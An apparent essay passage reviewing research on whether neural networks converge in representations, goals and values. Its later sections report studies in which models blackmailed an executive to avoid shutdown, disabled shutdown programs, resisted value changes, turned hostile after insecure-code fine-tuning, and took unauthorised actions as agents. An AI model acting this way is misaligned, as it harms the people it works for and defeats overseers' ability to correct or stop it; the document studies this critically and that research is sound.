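The other reason is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This means 4 comparisons for two networks with 2 layers each, and 1,024 for two with 32 layers each. If chance scores averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest of 4 independent scores would average about 0.12 and the highest of 1,024 about 0.165. Neighbouring layers are similar, so their scores are not independent and the real effect is smaller, but it still raises the scores of deeper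 networks.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They pair each picture with a random caption, find the highest score over all layers, and repeat this many times. The score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed becomes the new zero:

corrected score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and anything below the threshold becomes zero.

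Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of an image network and a language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before correction and 0.45 after, and they found no systematic increase with model size after correction. The correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

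*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing nearest neighbours with CKA changes two things at once. Nearest neighbours is a local measure that ignores distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on the exact strength of each similarity. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It joins the 1,024 inputs in each network with the shortest set of links that connects them all, which always has 1,023 links, and counts the links the two networks share. Unrelated networks would share about two.

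All 204 pairs shared more links than chance, and more capable networks generally shared more. You and colleagues conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But the new measure partly overlaps with the old one, because the shortest set of links always joins each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. This may be why the two measures ranked the pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.97).

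You and colleagues then required the networks to agree on distances as well. They gave each shared link a weight that falls as the two networks disagree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log(length in A / length in B)| / τ)

A smaller τ makes the test stricter.

| τ | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Share of the nearest-neighbour score left | Share of the linking score left |
|---|---|---|---|
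| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores have to fall as the test gets stricter, so the fall alone proves little. All three rows are roughly what one would expect if the length of a shared link typically differed by about 15% between networks. That difference can be larger than it sounds, because distances within a wide layer often don't vary much. More importantly, the upward trend with capability flattened as the test became stricter. The representations of better networks match more closely on which things are related, but there is much less evidence that they match more closely on how strongly those things are related.

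Other measures can underestimate alignment. Networks often store more features than they have units, so one unit may respond to parts of both cats and cars. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, studied what happens when two networks learn the same features but mix them differently. If a unit in one network responds to a single feature, and its best match in the other mixes three features equally, their correlation is 0.58. In small artificial networks, separating the mixed features sharply raised the measured alignment, as long as both networks had learned most of the same features. This problem affects measures that match individual units or predict them from another network, as most comparisons with brains do.

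### A proof that hard tasks force agreement

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a mathematical version of the argument from many tasks. The title refers to the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Yamins and Nayebi call two networks weakly aligned if weighted sums of one network's units, plus constants, reproduce the other's activity. Strong alignment requires individual units to match, apart from their scale.

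Their first theorem shows that weak alignment in two adjacent layers can force strong alignment. Many networks use units that output zero until their input passes a threshold and then rise in a straight line. The threshold puts a kink in the unit's response, and the next layer inherits it. Weighted sums can stretch or combine straight lines, but they can't remove a kink or move it to a different input. So if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after the kinks, the kinks must occur at the same inputs, which means that the units responsible must match. The theorem guarantees that:

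share of matching units ≥ units the task requires / units in the layer

If a task needs at least 60 working units, at least 75% of the units in a layer of 80 match. In a layer of 6,000, only 1% are guaranteed to match.

A second group of theorems shows that weak alignment in the last layer spreads back through the earlier layers. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for hard tasks.

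Real networks are usually much larger than their tasks require. Frankle and Carbin's network for reading digits, for example, did about as well after losing more than 96% of its weights. The guarantee may therefore be weak for the networks people use, even if their units match more often than the guarantee requires. The theorems also assume that both networks have a similar layered architecture and the same kind of unit. They give a reason why two networks of one general type should agree, but little reason to expect a transformer to agree with a state-space model, and even less to expect either to agree with a brain.

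Whether systems learn the same representations also depends on the form of their world models. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies models that predict what will follow each action. In the most general kind, two models can make identical predictions while their hidden states have quite different structures, even when small errors are allowed in matching them. But if the models have to use linear operations, the smallest ones that make nearly the same predictions can all be mapped onto a common model with little error. Cifuentes suspects that trained networks favour the linear kind but knows of no experiment that has found it in them.

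### Separating architecture, objective and data

None of these results identifies what makes trained networks alike. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four components of a deep learning system: architecture, data, task and learning rule. Cannell's factors correspond to the first three, but he leaves out the learning rule. Researchers can estimate the effect of each component by changing it while keeping the others as constant as possible.

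In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025), Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues tested whether image networks that represent one set of pictures similarly also represent another set similarly. This depended heavily on the training objective. Networks trained on images without labels kept their pattern of similarities across sets better than networks trained to classify pictures or match them with text. A high alignment score on one collection of photographs may therefore not carry over to another, which matters for the Platonic hypothesis because its main test across images and text used a single collection.

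Much of the remaining evidence comes from comparing networks with brains. Researchers show the same pictures to a network and to a person or monkey, then look for weighted sums of the network's units that predict the activity at each place in the visual cortex. They test the predictions on new pictures. Yamins and Nayebi write that in such studies, networks that are better at their tasks tend to predict brain activity better, and the order of a network's layers usually matches the order of areas in the brain.

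According to Cannell, neural networks resemble brains because both learn by predicting their input. If he is right, networks trained on other objectives should resemble the brain less, and untrained networks should hardly resemble it at all.

*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) compared 224 networks with activity in the human visual cortex. With other factors held constant, convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity about equally well. Networks trained on images alone also did about as well as networks trained to match images with text. The choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

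That is good evidence for Cannell's broader view that data matters more than architecture, but it also means the precise objective made little difference. Networks did not need to be trained to predict hidden or future input to match the brain well. Conwell and colleagues also warn that their method may be too flexible, because many networks with clearly different representations predicted the brain equally well. A weighted sum can use only the useful part of a layer, so two networks might match the same brain without closely matching each other.

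In 2025, Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner reported in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* that convolutional networks can resemble visual cortex before any training. They left the filters at random values, pooled activity over neighbouring positions, and found that networks with many more filters predicted activity in the visual cortex of monkeys and humans much better than networks with fewer. Enlarging transformers and fully connected networks in the same way helped little, so extra units alone can't explain the improvement.

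An untrained network hasn't learned to predict anything, so shared prediction can't explain why it resembles the brain. The likely explanation is its architecture, since a convolutional network processes small regions of an image first and combines them over larger areas, much as the visual cortex does. With enough random filters, some combination of them will respond roughly as a given patch of cortex does.

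The two studies are compatible if architecture matters most before training and less afterwards. A convolutional network starts out somewhat similar to the cortex, while a transformer has to become similar by learning from images. This is consistent with convolutional networks and vision transformers reaching similar accuracy after learning from billions of pictures. Yamins and Nayebi also note that trained networks typically predict brain activity better than untrained ones. Cannell's view of architecture therefore holds up fairly well for trained vision systems, but his appeal to prediction explains only part of the resemblance.

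### Agreement on the question and disagreement on the answer

Most studies of alignment compare how networks encode an input, which may differ from how they use it. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave language models 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and recorded each layer's activity at the last word of the question, before the model had written anything. The main comparison covered 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

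For each model, they found the first layer at which a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. They treated this as the point where the model commits to an answer. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They inferred that the models encode questions in similar ways but work out their answers differently.

The models' representations were also more alike on questions that most models got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). A nearest-neighbour measure gave the same ranking (0.645 and 0.584). The Platonic hypothesis would suggest the opposite, because models should agree most where they represent reality correctly. In mathematics, however, CKA was lower on the hard questions (0.76) than on the easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods,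 so models that succeed have to work alike, but they proposed this only after seeing the result.

These figures need some caution. The first layer where a classifier can detect success isn't necessarily the layer that determines it. The paper also reports an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The CKA scores aren't corrected for width, which matters because the groups of hard and easy questions contained only about 200 questions each. With 200 inputs, two unrelated networks with 3,000 random units each would have a CKA of about 0.94. The nearest-neighbour scores are more reliable, and they support the finding about hard and easy questions.

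Untrained versions of the models had more similar representations than the trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. They were also more similar on a nearest-neighbour measure. All of the models were transformers, so their initial similarity presumably came from their shared design, and training then reduced it. This shows that a high score between two transformers may have little to do with what they have learned, but it doesn't rule out convergence at larger scales.

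Usama and Chang also tested whether the models used the information they shared. A classifier trained to spot correct answers in one model was right 66% of the time in another, though always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. When the researchers removed the relevant signal from a model's activity, only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers changed, depending on the test. Two models can therefore contain the same information even if it has little effect on what either of them does.

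### Why a shared picture of the world doesn't imply shared goals

Two systems can have the same internal representations and opposite goals. Suppose two chess programs play each other. Both play better if they estimate more accurately how good the current position is for White, so they could use identical networks for the estimate. The program playing White then picks moves that raise the estimate, while the program playing Black picks moves that lower it.

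The measures of alignment would miss this difference even if it were inside the representation. Suppose two networks have identical representations, except that one marks positions that are good for White with a positive number and the other with a negative one. Reversing the sign of one number in every list doesn't change the distances between positions, so each position keeps the same neighbours and the similarity tables stay the same. Both measures would give a score of 1.

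None of the three proposed causes of convergence determines which outcomes an agent will try to bring about. Learning many tasks favours a representation that is useful for all of them, and agents with different goals can share such a representation. A larger network is better at finding it, and a preference for simplicity removes needless complications from it.

Goals can still affect representations. Nayebi argued that an agent needs to represent only the distinctions its tasks depend on, so a low alignment score might be a hint that two agents have different goals. A high score is much weaker evidence that they have the same goals, since the chess programs would score perfectly despite their different goals. Researchers therefore have to look at a system's choices to learn what it values.

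Convergence could nevertheless help with Cannell's safety proposal. He wants AI systems to care about what other agents want, which requires the systems to represent those wants. If capable networks tend to represent other agents' wants in similar ways, developers who found this representation in one network would have a better chance of finding it in the next. They would still have to make the system care about those wants.

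## Whether trained systems end up with the same goals

Two language models from different companies might refuse the same request and give the same reason. On the strongest reading of Cannell's premise, they agree because both are intelligent, but they might also agree because they learned from similar text, received similar rewards or have similar architectures. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the text, rewards and architecture separately. Testing two versions of each would require eight combinations, and each combination would need several runs because chance also affects what a network learns.

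The leading models are built and trained in similar ways. Most, including the hybrids, use transformer components, and they learn from much of the same human text before going through similar later training. Developers select text differently, reward somewhat different behaviour and write their own guidelines, but nearly all of them want a helpful assistant that refuses dangerous requests. Some models also learn from other models' answers. The more capable models have usually had more text and more elaborate later training, so capability doesn't vary independently of training.

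| Comparison | Architecture | Data | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models from different developers | Mostly transformer components | Overlapping human text | Similar aims, different details |
| Small and large models in one family | Same plan, different size | Mostly the same | Mostly the same |
| Repeated runs with different random seeds | Same | Same | Same |
| Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4 | Different | Same | None beyond predicting text |

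The last row comes closest to testing architecture, but nobody seems to have compared the goals or values of such models. There also seems to be no published comparison that includes diffusion language models, which start with masked or scrambled text and fill it in over several passes. The existing evidence is less direct, and shows how far goals can differ when the architecture stays the same and how similar preferences become when nearly everything is similar.

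### Different goals under one architecture

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged monsters, but they often ran past it to the end of the level. They had kept their skills but were pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The agent that came to value keys as well as chests is another example from the same paper.

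In every training level, getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end earned the same reward, so the reward couldn't train the agents towards one goal rather than the other. The agents failed much less often when the researchers put the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels. More varied data therefore helps, but only if it includes situations in which the competing goals lead to different actions, and a designer has to think of those situations beforehand.

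Chance can affect which of these goals a system learns. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents mostly went for the yellow gem, apparently guided more by colour than by shape. In a follow-up study, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. The preference could change when they repeated the same training with a different random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and other random choices.

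McCoy, Min and Linzen had found similar variation in language in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020). They trained 100 copies of one pretrained network, BERT, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the last layer. On ordinary test sentences, their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. But when they had to recognise, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

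Training runs do not always vary this much. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained Pythia models of five sizes with nine new seeds each, and most runs developed in much the same way, with a few outliers. This is probably because predicting a large amount of text determines most of what these models learn, whereas McCoy's examples rarely required knowing who had visited whom. Seeds should therefore matter most for behaviour that the training does not determine. Neither language study measured goals, so they show only how a final goal could vary between runs that look the same on every ordinary test.

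Small changes in data can have larger effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The architecture, earlier training and code were the same in both cases, and the two resulting models were about equally capable, so their difference in character came from the apparent reason for writing the code.

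Byrnes goes further and expects a thousand reward functions to produce a thousand sets of desires. Nobody has tested this on a brain-like system, but game-playing programs offer a narrow version of the experiment. The same self-play method can produce a strong player of chess or of antichess, in which each side tries to lose all its pieces. Both programs become good at looking ahead, but this doesn't make their aims any more alike.

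Cannell could accept all this. In an exchange with Byrnes, he wrote that the real question is whether an AGI pursues its own empowerment or ours. On this view, systems share the goal of empowerment but can differ in whose power they try to increase. Two systems that differ in this way could spend years on the same research and then fight over the results. Byrnes also expects the systems he describes to act alike for a while, so early similarity can't show which view is right.

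### Preferences that grow more alike

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed language models two outcomes at a time, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question with the options in both orders. The 500 outcomes they used make 124,750 possible pairs, so a program chose the most informative ones to ask about.

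They then looked for scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x averages 1.0, y averages 0.4 and each has a variance of 0.18, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

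The researchers did this for 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones. These utilities better described the choices of models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The most capable models also had more similar utilities, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence.

Part of the increase could come from less noise in the larger models' scores. Suppose the underlying values of any two models, large or small, have a correlation of 0.8. If only 30% of the variation in a small model's scores is stable and the rest is noise, two small models will show a correlation of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Two large models with 90% stable variation will show 0.72. The correlation would rise because the values became easier to measure, even though they hadn't converged. The researchers' results make this a serious possibility, because the smaller models were less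 decisive and more often had circular preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Less noise wouldn't explain why the large models agree with each other, though.

That agreement can also hide big differences. Most people would rather receive a parrot than lose a hand, and two models that agree on many such easy choices will have similar utilities even if they disagree on hard ones. For example, suppose the obvious part of an outcome's value has a variance of 4 and the disputed part has a variance of 1. If two models agree completely on the first part and their values for the second are uncorrelated, their overall utilities will have a correlation of 0.8.

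Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text causes the convergence, and another of their results supports this. They asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and various amounts up to five years later. As models got larger, their choices fitted a hyperbolic discount curve better and an exponential one worse. Exponential discounting uses a constant discount factor, so a choice between two payments doesn't change as their dates get closer. Under hyperbolic discounting, it can. For example, if a payment's value is its amount divided by one plus the number of months until it arrives, $150 in 13 months beats $100 in 12, but a year later $100 now beats $150 in a month. People also discount roughly hyperbolically. Models would be unlikely to pick up this human inconsistency if greater intelligence were moving them towards ideal planning.

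The researchers also deliberately changed a model's preferences. They simulated a citizens' assembly using profiles from US census data and trained the model towards the assembly's choices, which reduced its political bias, including on new questions. A given level of ability therefore does not force models to have similar values. Most of the models had clustered together on 150 US policy proposals, but a developer with different political aims could presumably have trained one to prefer different policies.

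### Whether the rankings are goals

A model that has to choose between "A" and "B" will produce a ranking even if it has no preference. *Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries far more than in others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this result in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They also found a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale that forced a preference, but when they added "No preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

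This result doesn't prove that GPT-4o is indifferent. Developers train models to give the answer that all lives are equal, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model's statements may contradict a preference that shows up in its choices. A person with a hidden bias might also take the neutral option. But the result makes the forced rankings harder to interpret, because a slight habit of picking one country's name could look like a conviction. Models that learned from similar text might share such habits. Khan and colleagues tested only one model on this question and didn't examine whether different models' values converge.

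A model's ranking should also stay consistent when the outcomes change slightly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For an endangered species, the versions might range from survival in a few zoos to recovery across its old range. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A model that prefers the middle version to a cure for some disease should prefer a better version to the same cure at least as often.

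When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. They were less consistent when they compared each version with an unrelated outcome. Across 16 model configurations, better versions were always at least as likely to be chosen as worse ones in only 59.5% of these comparisons. This percentage didn't rise steadily with model size. With reasoning switched off, it was 25.3% for the smallest GPT-5.4 model, 54.1% for the middle one and 41.3% for the largest. Reasoning raised all three percentages, and the middle model still had the highest.

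A single small dip in its score is enough for a model to fail the test, but a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes, because its score never falls from zero. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, at 80.1%, but its choices changed little between versions, and only 58% of its comparisons showed a reliable upward trend. So the experiment casts doubt on the claim that coherence grows with capability, but it doesn't provide a clean measure of coherence. Ajayi and colleagues also didn't compare models' values with each other, and two models could be incoherent in the same way.

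GLM-4.5 Base, which had learned only to predict text, had the lowest score, 10.1%. The version of GLM-4.5 with further training scored 79.5% without reasoning. The researchers tested the base model differently, using the probabilities it gave each answer, which may have produced more small dips. If the gap is mostly real, further training creates much of the order in a model's preferences. That would make it harder to compare values in Pythia and Mamba, which had no such training.

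Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models act on their preferences. They first measured the preferences of seven models and fitted utilities that correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they gave each model a writing task framed as a competition and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the promised outcome.

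| Change to the instructions | Share of decided comparisons it won |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal to do well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the model's role | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could have written better, since an appeal to do well usually improved their writing. Promised outcomes that were harmful did make their work worse. The researchers had picked those outcomes as things that developers had probably trained models to oppose, so a trained aversion seems to have affected the models' work even though their own rankings did not.

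Other possible explanations are that the model treats the sponsor as fictional, or that it puts similar effort into any acceptable cause, as a professional translator would. The researchers measured the quality of writing, not what a model does when it can bring about an outcome itself. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, but the models only stated these choices and didn't act on them. Until someone shows that the rankings guide what models do over long tasks, convergence between rankings is weak evidence that final goals converge.

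### Similar answers and different characters

Models from different companies also give similar answers even when a request has many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They used another program to score how similar the answers were in meaning. On a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe an iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o even used several of the same phrases.

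Unrelated answers are a poor baseline, because any two descriptions of a phone case will have a lot in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the original paper's main threshold for convergence. The original paper's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Nobody has measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

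In the most famous example, a metaphor about time, Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 80.5% of the answers from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of a set that Jiang and colleagues had shared. The weaver was much rarer, and the remaining answers used many other images. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that different prompts made the answers more varied. That suggests the river is a default rather than a goal, since changing the prompt should have less effect on a goal.

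Jiang and colleagues suggest that training on shared data sources, or on text written by other models, may explain the similar wording, though they couldn't check because companies keep their training data secret. Similar wording is weak evidence that two models have the same goals, since a charity and a fraudster have different goals but might send almost identical letters asking for money.

The models look less alike when a request puts two good things in conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 410,000 such requests for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. In one, a user has half an hour before a board meeting and wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. A model can do as the user asks, insist on accuracy or look for a compromise.

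The researchers tested 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the conflicting values. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, Gemini to emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to efficiency. For some other values, such as social equity, the pattern varied from model to model.

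Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to cause disagreement, so these numbers don't measure how often models differ in ordinary use. Claude models and OpenAI's o3 wrote the requests, and Claude also scored the answers, which may have favoured some distinctions over others. Still, the models had broadly similar architectures and overlapping training text, so their differences probably come largely from later training, where developers have the most freedom. Models from the same developer sometimes disagreed too, including Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet.

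These findings are compatible with *Utility Engineering*, because its list of outcomes included many easy choices, while Zhang's team looked for hard ones. The hard choices matter more for safety, because a powerful system's goals become visible when it can't have everything it values.

Similar internal representations don't remove such differences either. Usama and Chang found that pairs of models that answered a question differently had slightly more similar representations of it than pairs that gave the same answer (CKA 0.951 versus 0.906). Their test used problems with right answers, but the result gives no sign that models must represent a question differently to answer it differently.

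Models can also become alike for reasons unrelated to intelligence. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed or trained a "teacher" model to have a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student often came to prefer owls too. This generally worked only when the teacher and student started from the same model or closely matching ones.

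Cloud and colleagues explain this by proposing that two networks with the same starting weights respond to training in matching ways. When the student learns to copy the teacher's numbers, its weights move in the same direction as the teacher's did, so it acquires the trait too. In a network with different starting weights, training on the same numbers moves the weights in a different direction. So even if different networks represent owls similarly, a liking for owls needn't have the same form in each. This could make models from one developer resemble each other if the company trains new ones on the output of old ones.

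It's unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that keeps a network's original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. Researchers had found the effect in small versions of Qwen and Gemma and in several of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works, so it may use LoRA. If LoRA is responsible, the effect may matter little when developers train all of a model's weights.

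### Tests of instrumental goals

The power-seeking theorems suggest that models with different final goals could still share instrumental ones. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value things as means to an end, using 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. If one starting point leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20% of the time, an agent that cares only about the ending should value the first at 70% of the way from the bad ending's value to the good ending's, and the second at 20%. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, which suggests the models were using what they knew about causes and effects.

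The researchers rated how much power each outcome would give an AI and whether it involved coercion. Models moderately favoured outcomes with non-coercive power, but larger models didn't favour them more, and most larger models were more opposed to coercive power. If greater intelligence made models want power for its usefulness, both kinds should have become more attractive. This pattern more likely comes from human scruples in the training data, as Thorstad's objection would suggest. Larger models did show more reluctance to have their values changed, which fits Bostrom's argument that agents protect their goals. All of these are stated preferences, though, with the weaknesses already described.

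In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested the behaviour of 16 models from several developers by putting them in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Models sometimes did so even when their assigned goal didn't conflict with the company's plans and the only threat was being replaced.

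This looks like instrumental convergence across developers, but the scenario gave the models a threat, a secret and few other ways to avoid the threat. All the models had also been trained on fiction with similar stories. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

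In a simpler test, described in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes disabled the shutdown program, in up to 97% of runs under some conditions. The rate depended on how clearly they were instructed to allow the shutdown, whether the wording suggested that their survival was at stake, and where in the prompt the instruction appeared.

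Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, examined an earlier version of this test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They argued that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they added to the instructions that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. A strong desire to survive would probably not vanish after one clarifying sentence. But a desire to finish the task is also a reason to stay running, which is all instrumental convergence requires. These experiments therefore support convergence on means under some conditions, but give little reason to think the models value survival for its own sake.

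In 2026, agents from several developers took unauthorised actions during tests, and some of these actions affected real organisations. These incidents are weak evidence about the agents' final goals, because the agents had tasks to complete or scores to earn, and more access can help with almost any such task. Two agents that break into the same server may do so for different reasons. The developers had also trained their agents in similar ways, so even a shared desire for access wouldn't show that intelligence had produced it. An observer would have to see what an agent does with its access after finishing its task to learn what it ultimately wants.
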